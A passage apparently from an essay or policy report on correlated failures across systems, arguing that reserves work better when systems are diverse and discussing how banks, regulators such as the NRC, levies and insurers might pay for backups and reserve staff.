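If ten systems each fail independently with probability 0.6, doubling the reserve to cover four failures instead of two achieves little by itself. If the systems are also made sturdier, so that they fail half as often, the doubled reserve is enough 85 per cent of the time. But if the shock makes all ten fail together 60 per cent of the time and none otherwise, a reserve for eight failures is enough no more often than a reserve for two. A large reserve is therefore more useful when the systems are diverse.

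A reserve for eight systems would be mostly idle, since on average only one is down in normal times. Organisations could save money by staffing the reserve with trained people who have other jobs. But if a pandemic kept half of them at home, the reserve could cover only four systems.

### Who would pay

A company that pays for these defences gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a second, different system costs a bank $1 million a year and reduces the expected losses from joint failures by $5 million a year. The bank would bear only $400,000 of those losses, and the rest would fall on its customers, other banks and taxpayers. The bank would reject the system even though society would gain a net $4 million a year. It would also worry about competitors that use a single model, which is cheaper and, in most years, just as good.

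A regulator can solve this by making everyone pay, as the NRC does for reactors. Plant owners pay first and probably pass some of the cost on to electricity customers. But if a rule listed approved backups, most companies might buy the cheapest one and create a new monoculture. The NRC avoids this by leaving the choice of backup to the applicant, who must justify it. Similarly, the civil aviation guidelines that Littlewood and colleagues describe do not prescribe diverse software, and a company that wants credit for using it must demonstrate its specific benefits.

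Reserve staff are easier to fund through a levy on all the organisations that might need them, because each would otherwise hope to rely on the others' spending. Ideally, the levy would depend on how likely an organisation's systems are to fail in a shock, not on how often they fail in normal years. Governments are the natural funders of simulated crises and archives of crisis data, because any builder could use these without reducing their value to others. Insurers could charge lower premiums to clients with a tested fallback, but they would first have to find out which models their clients use.
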